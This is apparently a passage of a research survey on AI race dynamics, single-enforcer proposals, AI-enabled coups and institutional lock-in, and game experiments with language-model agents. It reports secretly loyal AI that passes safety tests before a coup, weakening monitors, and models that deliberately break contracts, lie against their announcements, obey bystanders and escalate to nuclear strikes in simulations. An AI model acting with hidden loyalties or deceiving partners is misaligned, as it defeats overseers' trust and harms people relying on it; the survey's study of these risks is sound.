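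- If C is below about 2.3, racing is better whatever the rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma.
- If C is between about 2.3 and 2.8, each state wants to do what the other does, as in a stag hunt.
- If C is above about 2.8, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

If each racing state added only a 1% risk, C would have to reach about 49 before a state would pause, even if its rival was certain to pause. Two governments could therefore accept the same theory but choose opposite policies because they disagreed about the risk.

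Roussel and colleagues also vary the states' relative strength. Racing is most tempting when the states are nearly equal. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but the weaker state may race in the hope of overtaking it. A smaller reward for winning makes a joint pause easier to sustain, as does some uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

The justification for modelling only two players is that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. Other states and companies might matter if AI became cheaper to develop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Even if the two leading states trusted each other completely, the least cautious of the remaining developers could decide the outcome.

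## Arguments about a single enforcer

If one developer got far enough ahead of the others, their caution would no longer matter. The leader could shut down their projects and impose its own rules on everyone without negotiating a treaty. It could then halt competitive selection, though it might not want to.

### A world government nobody agreed to

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide whose instructions its AI will follow. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would also settle cases the AI's written rules leave unclear and approve changes to those rules. The board would then control the AI and, by default, the project's later systems.

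AGI might then lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems would speed up AI research. If that happened fast enough, the board would gain a decisive strategic advantage unless someone restrained it in time. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and sabotage rival AI projects. The board could still give power back, for example by publishing the AI's weights, but only if it chose to.

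MacAskill and Hadshar call these capabilities speculative and present the note as work in progress. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves, how long that pace lasts and how much the project needs from outsiders. Disarming everyone else is probably the weakest step, because Fearon's argument about hidden warheads and submarines implies that a nuclear-armed country could resist even a much more advanced opponent.

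Other actors could also intervene earlier, and their chance of success depends on who runs the project. A private company is the easiest to stop, because its government can watch it and take it over by force. If a single government runs the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they get access to the weights. A coalition of governments would be harder to pressure, because it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful countries outside.

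MacAskill and Hadshar nevertheless prefer a coalition, because its members could restrain one another. Their proposal replaces outside checks with checks among the members, so it is safe only if those internal checks work. They also want countries outside the coalition to receive large benefits and credible promises that nobody will violate their sovereignty. Without these, the single-winner route could make the race more dangerous before ending it, because the prospect of a world government could drive outsiders to steal the model weights, cut corners on safety or attack.

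### How an AI institution could outlast its founders

Assadi's objection that a world government might last a million years and then break up assumes that institutions eventually fail. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could remove most of the usual reasons they fail. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-run institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its original goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper claims that this would be technically feasible, but does not argue that anyone is likely to do it.

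Past regimes fell to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after 12 years, or to their own soldiers and subjects. New technologies favoured new values, and leaders died and left power to people with different ideas. A worldwide institution staffed by AI systems would face no foreign armies. Its staff would not age, and they would not rebel if their goals stayed fixed.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would rule for only four more years if people did not age. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, so immortal leaders alone would not make a regime permanent.

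Copying protects the institution's goals from accidents. Suppose the institution stores a rule in several places, and each copy has a 1% chance of damage. If it follows the version that most copies contain, three copies reduce the chance of error to about 0.03%, and five reduce it to about 0.001%. This works only if the copies fail independently, as when a flood destroys one data centre and leaves the others intact. It does not protect against a flaw present in every copy.

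Rules also need interpretation, because no text covers every case. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, suggests training an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, then keeping an unaltered copy of it. Whenever a dispute arose, or newer systems seemed to be changing, the institution could restart that copy and consult it. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, how to interpret the United States Constitution.

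An institution without rivals could run such checks even if they were slow and expensive. It could also use AI systems no more capable than people and ban better ones that it did not trust. A developer still in a race lacks this freedom because every check delays it. The dominant institution might therefore inherit goals from AI systems built in a hurry, then use careful checks to preserve those goals.

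A single enforcer would also have to stop others from overthrowing it. Finnveden and his co-authors consider an extreme case in which one loyal AI watches each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would cut the cost to $7 trillion a year. A world made much richer by AI could afford that, and less surveillance might be enough.

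### Drift, stagnation and factions

Error correction preserves stored data, but it does not stop an AI from changing as it learns. An institution that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. If an AI's values are mixed up with the rest of its knowledge, as they seem to be in humans, new experience might gradually alter them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several safeguards. The institution could reset its AI systems often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and let many copies vote on important decisions. It could also explain a new problem to fresh copies of the original AI in different ways and compare their answers, since answers that depended on the order of the arguments would indicate a problem.

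But a fresh copy has to learn a great deal about a changed world before it can judge anything, and that learning might change its values. An institution determined to avoid this could ban the ideas that cause disagreement, which would stop philosophical progress. It could also halt technological progress, so that no situation arose which the original values did not cover. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while completely stagnant. If it stagnated too early, however, it would be unable to leave Earth before the ageing Sun ended life here.

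Stagnation would stop selection, but it fails the test's requirement that coordination leave room for the kinds of competition people want. Bad decisions would also be harder to notice. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A world institution would have no outside societies to be compared with. *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes this point about any world government, not only a dictatorship.

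Competition could also return inside the institution. Suppose the institution makes more copies of whichever inspection teams report the most violations. The teams quickest to see violations would multiply, even though nobody chose to make the enforcer harsher. A large institution would struggle to avoid both differences between its parts and rules that reward some parts with more resources.

If the staff were emulations of one loyal person, each copy might still care most about its own happiness, and the copies could come into conflict. AI systems that started out identical could also diverge as they had different experiences. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that if different parts of an institution each kept their own version of its values, the versions might diverge and cause conflict. A single central interpreter of those values would prevent that, but whoever captured the interpreter would control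 the whole institution. It would be safer to have several interpreters who settled their differences before anyone acted.

Resets and supervision would reduce the variation, and supervisors could look for faults that spread from system to system. But in Mohseni's model, monitors drawn from the same population as the systems they monitor get worse as the problem spreads. Using fresh copies of the original AI as supervisors would partly avoid this, since they have not taken part in the competition, but they would still share any flaw in the original.

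Distance makes the problem worse. Finnveden and his co-authors think that an institution could settle many galaxies without changing, provided that each expedition carried exact copies of its values and a rule for settling later disagreements. They cite Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* for the opposite view, in which settlers vary and the fastest spread furthest. The disagreement depends partly on how reliably values survive each trip. If each new colony's values had a one-in-a-thousand chance of drifting, a chain of a thousand colonies would have a 63% chance of at least one drift. A colony that drifted towards faster expansion could found more colonies than its neighbours, and no central authority would be near enough to stop it.

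### Rulers who no longer need people

Control of such an institution would matter even more if it could last. Dictators now depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these groups can refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI that could do these jobs would remove this limit on power.

A leader could openly demand obedient AI. In one of the report's scenarios, a government facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never make clear which comes first. If the robots then received illegal orders, they would carry them out.

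AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. If the head of an AI company replaced its staff with AI systems that follow all instructions, the head could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successors. Eventually an army might buy robots that pass every safety test and later take part in a coup. Researchers have already built small demonstrations of AI systems that hide their real goals until they have a chance to act on them.

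A third danger is that a few people might have sole access to the most capable AI. It could help them design weapons, plan a takeover or hack a state's existing military robots. They might not need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

After the coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped. If the coup happened in the country with the most advanced AI, the ruler might be able to use that lead to extend control to the rest of the world. This is a more direct path to a singleton than bargains in which leaders divide power, because the ruler would not need anyone else's consent. *Persistent Path-Dependence* adds that a dictatorship could eventually design its citizens to approve of it, which would make surveillance unnecessary. It also warns that people who seize power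 are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and military planning, and machines that can replace soldiers. It is strongest if these arrive before laws and safeguards. It is little help in estimating how likely a coup is, but the mechanism is simple enough that people could look for weaker forms of it today.

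### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether AI already helps a government control its population. They gathered news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. One contract required a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

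Local agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of usual variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly just before the unrest.

Beraja and colleagues tested whether the technology worked by using changes in the weather, such as thunder and rain, which affect whether people protest but which officials do not control. Simply comparing places with and without the technology would have been misleading, because agencies bought it where they expected trouble. In prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition for security, weather that usually encouraged unrest led to less unrest than it did where agencies had bought less. AI bought for other purposes, such as for use in public hospitals and schools, had no such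 effect.

Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted their hiring towards skilled desk jobs that complement AI. This supports part of the argument about coups, since the state needed fewer people to keep order. But it still needed many, including the officers who made the arrests, and AI had not replaced the army or the civil service.

The security contracts also made the companies more productive. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers, and the companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Political control may therefore reduce innovation less than many economists expect. Competition between states would then do less to remove repressive governments, as Carlsmith fears when he suggests that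 tyranny might be competitive.

The study relies on news reports, which censors can influence, although Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that the authorities have generally not censored news of local unrest. They also reject the conclusion that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their results, which concern one technology in one country several years ago, show that AI can strengthen an existing government, but not that it could let one person rule alone.

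### Several governments in control

MacAskill and Hadshar think that an AGI project run jointly by several democratic governments would be less likely to produce a dictatorship. In their illustration, each leader has a 20% chance of being someone who would try to take over the project. If a takeover required all four leaders to take part, the chance of one would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

The risk of a takeover depends on how many leaders it needs, which may be fewer than the number of members. MacAskill and Hadshar name eight countries as likely participants: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia. If any four of the eight could take over, many different groups could plot together, and the chance that at least four leaders were willing would rise to 5.6%.

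The calculation also assumes that the leaders' intentions are independent of one another. A war, an economic crisis or a popular authoritarian movement could affect many democracies at once. So could a secret loyalty in AI systems that they all bought from the same company. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a common cause leads all four leaders to support a takeover, while each leader's total risk of doing so remains 20%. The chance of a takeover is then about 5.1%, roughly thirty times the original figure.

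| Who must be willing to take over | Chance at any one time |
|---|---|
| One leader | 20% |
| Four particular leaders, with independent risks | 0.16% |
| Any four of eight leaders, with independent risks | 5.6% |
| Four particular leaders, with a 5% chance of a common cause | 5.1% |

If the 0.16% risk applied again after every change of leadership, the chance of at least one takeover in a hundred changes would be about 15%. A commenter on the essay raised the problem of correlated failures and argued that world institutions should be able to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

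Which countries join also affects the risk. In a poll across 24 countries, 64% approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join an AGI project. MacAskill and Hadshar use this as one argument against giving every country a vote. They also doubt the United States would accept a global democracy, and think insisting on one might lead the US to act alone.

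They would give each member a fixed share of the votes, with larger countries getting more. If votes followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent this, but the same commenter pointed out that the fastest-growing faction inside each democracy could still win its elections and so control the country's share. Competitive selection would then operate among voters instead of among states.

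Votes restrain the project only if its AI systems obey the result. *AI-Enabled Coups* therefore recommends that several independent groups have access to the most advanced AI, that outside experts check it for secret loyalties, and that armies buy their AI from more than one supplier. It also recommends that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup, and that governments avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

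That advice conflicts with the case for a coalition project. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that government control could concentrate power, since governments face fewer checks than companies. But they expect the government to take over a successful private project anyway, and they would prefer the government to prepare. Another commenter replied that elected officials have never had the opportunity to seize so much power so quickly, and that the past record of democracy therefore may not predict how they would behave.

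### Charters that expire

Nobody knows how to design a good world government for a world with superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want the first arrangement to be openly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. They cite Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites, as a precedent. By the renegotiation, people would have had more time to think and could get help from advanced AI.

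It would be difficult to make the governments running the project give up their power on time. By then they would have a decisive strategic advantage, and no outsider could punish them for breaking their promise to give it up. Intelsat's members never had that kind of power over everyone else.

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a short period in power could become a very long one. Leaders who are secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, then use those to secure the next 40. If the periods kept doubling, the leaders would have ruled for 1,270 years after seven of them. They would not have to plan this at the start, because at each stage they might only want to protect what they valued from whoever came next.

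AI that could make a government permanent might also be used to keep it temporary. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution could resist every kind of change except those its founders approved of, such as changes made through democratic votes or moral reflection. An AI enforcer could protect a renegotiation date in the same way, by refusing to obey the interim government once its term had ended. This would help only if the founders built the limit into the AI before the interim government gained control of it, and if nobody could retrain or replace the AI afterwards. The founders would also need to decide what happens if the talks fail. Extending the term automatically would reward leaders who blocked agreement, but shutting down the enforcer automatically could restart the race.

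### An enforcer with only a few rules

An enforcer might be less dangerous if it prevented a few disasters and otherwise left people alone. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that a dominant institution might keep its position by stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or settling parts of space beyond its reach. It might not need to control what people say or believe, because they could not overthrow it anyway.

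These rules would protect the institution but would not stop value erosion. Without building any weapons, the uploads in Bostrom's scenario could outsource their mental functions until nobody was conscious. To prevent that, the enforcer would need something like the taxes and subsidies he proposes, and it would have to know how digital minds earned and spent their income.

An enforcer that also banned conquest might achieve more. The law would give defenders the advantage, so groups could keep their own way of life beside more competitive neighbours. The enforcer would still have to divide up unclaimed resources in space, or the fastest groups would take nearly all of them. *Persistent Path-Dependence* considers several methods. First come, first served would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour the richest. If groups could then defend their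 shares forever, an unfair division would be permanent.

An enforcer with few rules would still need enough force to defeat any country that broke one of them, and whoever captured it could use that force for something else. The rules might also expand. A ban on dangerous weapons could become a ban on research that might lead to them, and then require inspectors in every laboratory. Carlsmith's worry that people who restrict competition will end up protecting their own position applies at each step.

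It might be possible to limit an enforcer's machines as well as its rules. For example, its weapons could be built not to work outside certain areas, and different AI systems might have to agree before using them. These limits would have to survive attempts by the enforcer's own operators to remove them.

### Whether the leading power could bind itself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even after AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. If it could, rivals would have less reason to attack before it gained that advantage. The paper focuses on the American government because American companies might develop such AI first, and the government could buy it or take control of it.

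Ordinary promises have two problems. Consequences that would deter the United States from breaking a promise today might matter little once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The country's intentions might also change, because new leaders could take office or existing ones could become more ambitious when they saw that domination was possible.

Spending money to show good intentions does not help much. Suppose the United States makes a costly gesture to reassure China. A restrained US government would pay for it to avoid a war. An aggressive one would pay at least as readily, since avoiding the war would also give it a chance to dominate China later. China therefore could not tell from the gesture which kind of government it faced.

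A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but in Patell and Guest's model, both kinds of government keep the promise only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination. An aggressive government that gains 50 from domination and loses 10 in reputation by breaking its promise still comes out 40 ahead. Loss of reputation is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, because voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate.

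Patell and Guest also examine more unusual methods:

- **Chips held abroad.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. However, the United States might try to capture the chips at the same moment as it attacked.
- **Weapons that only defend.** Their software would let them fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to check that the limits were real and that no large force without them existed. Both sides would also have a reason to deceive the weapons about whether an attack had taken place.
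- **Automatic penalties.** Evidence of an American first strike could trigger the shutdown of important data centres or weapons. A false alarm would then be disastrous, and the United States could build new systems that lacked the trigger.

The United States could also train its AI systems to refuse to help violate other countries' sovereignty. But developers cannot yet make such refusals fully reliable, and rivals would need to know that the United States had no secret system without the restriction. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might do research that someone else could turn into weapons.

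Patell and Guest conclude that if rivals were certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage, it would be very difficult to convince them that it would not use that advantage to dominate them. Real rivals are likely to be less sure, which makes them easier to convince. Suppose a rival would lose 20 by starting a war now and 100 if the United States later dominated it. It should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 60% chance that the United States will get it, and an 80% chance that the United States would then use it, the chance of domination is 24%. Lowering only the last figure to 60% reduces the chance of domination to 18%, which is enough to prevent the attack. If the rival were certain that AI could provide the advantage and that the United States would get it, the United States would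 have to lower the last figure from 80% to below 20%.

The reassurance might also be needed only until the rival caught up or the two sides reached a broader agreement. But Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the stronger methods today, because those methods would limit its sovereignty.

Restraint also limits what a single enforcer could do about competitive selection. If it used its weapons only in response to attacks, it could protect other countries from conquest, but it could not stop one of them from adopting a harmful practice that helped it outgrow the rest. To stop that, the enforcer would need permission to intervene, and its rivals would have to trust it not to use that permission as an excuse to dominate them.

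## Experiments with AI agents and AI mediators

An AI enforcer, treaty bot or joint successor would be useful only if AI systems kept agreements even when there was more to gain by breaking them. Researchers test this by using language models as agents that make the decisions in a game or negotiation.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a deal that would have helped them all. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by fixing prices. The report also lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely: unequal information, networks that spread errors, selection pressures, unstable feedback between agents, weak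 commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and new security weaknesses.

Most of the experiments are designed to detect conflict. A high rate of cooperation in them is not always desirable, since agents that fixed prices together would also score well.

### Shared resources and public goods

In GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), agents share a lake of fish, a pasture or the air their factories pollute. In the fishing version, agents decide privately each month how much to catch, and then talk. The fish breed again, but the stock collapses if the group takes too many. Smaller models consistently used up the resource. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes adding a reminder to the prompt that there will be less next month if everyone takes more than a certain amount. The reminder helps, so some of the overfishing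 probably came from a failure to think ahead.

Unlike GovSim, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) included selection among agents, which played a game about generosity. Twelve agents running on the same model started with 10 units each and met a new partner in each of 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent could give units to the other, which received twice the amount given. The donor could see how the recipient had recently treated others. After each game the richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

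If every agent had always given everything, they would have finished with an average of 30,720 units. Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative over the generations in three of its five runs. GPT-4o became less cooperative in all five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash became more cooperative in some runs before cooperation collapsed. How much agents gave at the start seemed to matter. In the three runs where Claude became more cooperative, agents gave away at least 50% of their units on average in the first generation, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

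In a second version, donors could pay to take twice that amount from a partner. Claude's groups did somewhat better with this option, though they almost never used it. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

These results suggest that cooperation can survive selection, but selection may not have caused the increase in cooperation. New Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents wrote meaner ones. Claude's groups might therefore have become more generous even if survivors had been chosen at random. To address this, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) adds a comparison group without selection. It also withholds the market's rules from the agents so they cannot plan around them.

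Better reasoning did not lead to more cooperation in the next test. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave each of seven agents 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds. Agents could put tokens into a shared pot, which grew by 60% and was then divided equally among the group. If all seven were in the group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it put in, so it always ended up with more by keeping its tokens. Agents could also choose a group whose members could reward or punish one another at their own expense.

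| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People in an earlier version of the experiment contributed about 18.3 tokens and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the traditional models mostly used rewards. The prompt did not give the agents a goal, so the differences between models probably came from training. Not all the reasoning models free-rode; o3-mini at medium effort never did.

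### Contracts, mediators and reputation

The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely closed among more recent models, because both kinds defect. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the prisoner's dilemma and three related games, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Every model was told to maximise its own points. In games played once, all the recent models defected nearly every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

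The researchers then added arrangements that could make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. One was a contract that moves points between players depending on what they do. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A contract could make a lone defector give the other player 2 points. Against a cooperator, defecting would then bring 3 − 2 = 1 point, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating would bring 0 + 2 = 2 points, compared with 1 for defecting. Cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

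The models wrote the contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In another arrangement, they voted on a mediator, a program that follows a published plan and chooses moves for every player who delegates to it. Tewolde and colleagues also tested repeated games with the same partners, and games with changing partners whose past behaviour was visible.

To see whether cooperation would last, the researchers simulated users who switch to whichever models earn more. The six models began with equal shares of the population, and the simulation ran for 1,000 steps. In the table, 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

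| Arrangement | Average payoff with equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 23% | not tested |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 32% | not tested |
| Repeated games | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Here the cooperation came from the arrangement, since the same models defected without it. Selection reduced cooperation when nothing protected cooperators, but increased it when cooperating was advantageous. This agrees with the theoretical models in which enforcement has to remove the cheater's advantage. The test of selection was limited, however, because only the mix of models changed, and no developer could retrain a model to find a loophole in the contracts.

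Reputation was surprisingly bad at sustaining cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, and more information about past games slightly reduced cooperation. An agreement that relied on AI systems to shun cheaters might therefore lead to general distrust.

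Contracts also did not guarantee a fair division of the payoffs. Before selection, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff under contracts, while Claude averaged 56%, partly because it was sometimes too generous. Universal defection remained a stable outcome in theory, as with programs that read each other, because players could all refuse to sign.

### Promises that agents can break

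The game's software enforced the contracts in *CoopEval*, but *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) examined contracts that the parties were free to break. Language models played customers and suppliers who agreed on terms and then decided each turn whether to comply. Their opponents included a cooperative reference agent that responded to violations with violations of its own.

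GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most as a customer. It complied in 83% of the relevant turns but broke the contract without provocation in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold in return. As suppliers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 also earned more than the reference agent by defecting in up to 42% of games. A preliminary analysis of the models' written reasoning classed about 94% of customers' violations as deliberate, but only 56% of suppliers'.

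This is a simple commercial example of the commitment problem. The models were good at protecting themselves from cheats, and they retaliated in at least 89.5% of the games where retaliation was relevant. Retaliation cannot deter a violation on the last move, but a large enough deposit could. Selection by earnings would favour the models that broke their contracts here, at least while they met cooperative partners.

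Intentions are easier to study when researchers can compare what a model plans with what it announces. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, in six games of 10 rounds each. Where deception was most common, over 90% of the broken announcements were ones the model had already privately planned to break. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another, so honesty in one setting is weak evidence of honesty elsewhere.

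Mixed groups also had gaps in earnings, because some models treated announcements as binding and others did not. These gaps appeared at the start and lasted all 10 rounds. A treaty between AI systems from different companies would first need to define what counts as a promise.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models easily break public promises for their own benefit in single-round games, where there are no later rounds in which others could trust them less. It distinguishes violations that exploit others from those that leave everyone better off.

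Agents can also fail to keep promises without any selfish motive. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) studied group chats in which someone tells an agent that it no longer has to keep a promise. Only the person who received the promise should be able to release the agent from it. Smaller models kept a promise even after that person had released them from it, while larger models and those that reasoned first dropped it when anyone told them to. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who told them to take up the promise again. A clear rule and a running record of who had released whom corrected much of this. *Empty Commitments* (2026) describes agents that promise things they cannot do, such as acting at a later time when they will no longer be running.

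An AI enforcer would be dangerous in a dispute between states if one side could persuade it to release that side from the treaty, or if both sides relied on a check that it could never carry out.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Language models have now played the games in which programs read each other before choosing. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* first tested whether models understand such programs. It gave them the code for 239 repeated prisoner's dilemma strategies and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for 10 rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when every name in the code was replaced with meaningless text, so it was not just recognising famous strategies by name.

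The study then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two games. In each of 10 rounds, agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but did not earn much more than their opponents. After the first round, the programs relied less on reading the other program's code and more on what had happened in earlier rounds.

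The agents' prompts determined how cooperative they were, but whether that cooperation lasted depended on the game. In a simulated population playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, agents that pursued only their own score replaced both the honest and the deceptive ones. Simple rules such as copying the opponent's last move work well in the prisoner's dilemma, but a comparable rule for moving on a grid is harder to write.

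The models in these experiments read short programs that another model had written, not the other model itself. That model could write a different program in the next round, so a rival would still have to trust whatever was writing the code.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of rival nuclear-armed states. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in total. Every turn, each side predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

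The models' actions matched their announcements about 70% of the time overall. Claude's matched 84% of the time when the stakes were low, which built trust, but it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of its more serious moves. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, in some cases by escalating suddenly against opponents that had come to expect restraint.

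Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times only because the simulation sometimes replaces a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent accidents.

No model in the simulation chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The peaceful bargains in Fearon's theory require each side to accept less than it wants, so the simulation suggests that AI advisers could miss such bargains even when they understand their opponents well. Selecting models by their results would not have helped, because the restrained version of GPT-5.2 was the one that lost.

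The design may explain part of this. Every game ended with a winner, which gave the players little reason to compromise, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two. The study also had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models significantly more aggressive.

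### AI mediators between people

AI might also help people reach agreements that they would then keep themselves. The best-known test is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements for the group, and another predicts how strongly each person would endorse them. The group criticises the leading statement, and the system revises it.

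*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom took part in the trial in April and May 2023. The system was a specially trained version of Chinchilla, an early DeepMind model. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators by a modest margin. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%, where 50% would mean no preference.

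*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were also less divided after the process than before. The first statements weighted majority and minority views roughly in proportion, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more weight. Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions* describes a follow-up by the same team, a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The follow-up again found support for the group statements and a shift towards the majority opinion.

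The agreement came from combining a system trained to predict endorsement with a procedure that let people object. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should be free to keep disagreeing. A system rewarded for winning endorsement might also learn to write statements vague enough for both sides to accept, and vague terms are a poor basis for a treaty.

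*Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can summarise thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which saves time but again raises the question of whether an agent does what the person it represents wants. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such systems well.

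Participants in the Habermas Machine trials had little to lose by agreeing, because they were choosing a statement and nobody had to disarm, pay or reveal a secret afterwards. A better statement would not make rival governments trust each other's promises.

### What the games leave out

The agents in these studies play short games for points. A GovSim run lasts at most 12 simulated months. The models are also often out of date. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a GovSim study from August 2026, used GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Some of the games are so well known that the best strategies are probably in the models' training data, which may be why the models in *CoopEval* did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

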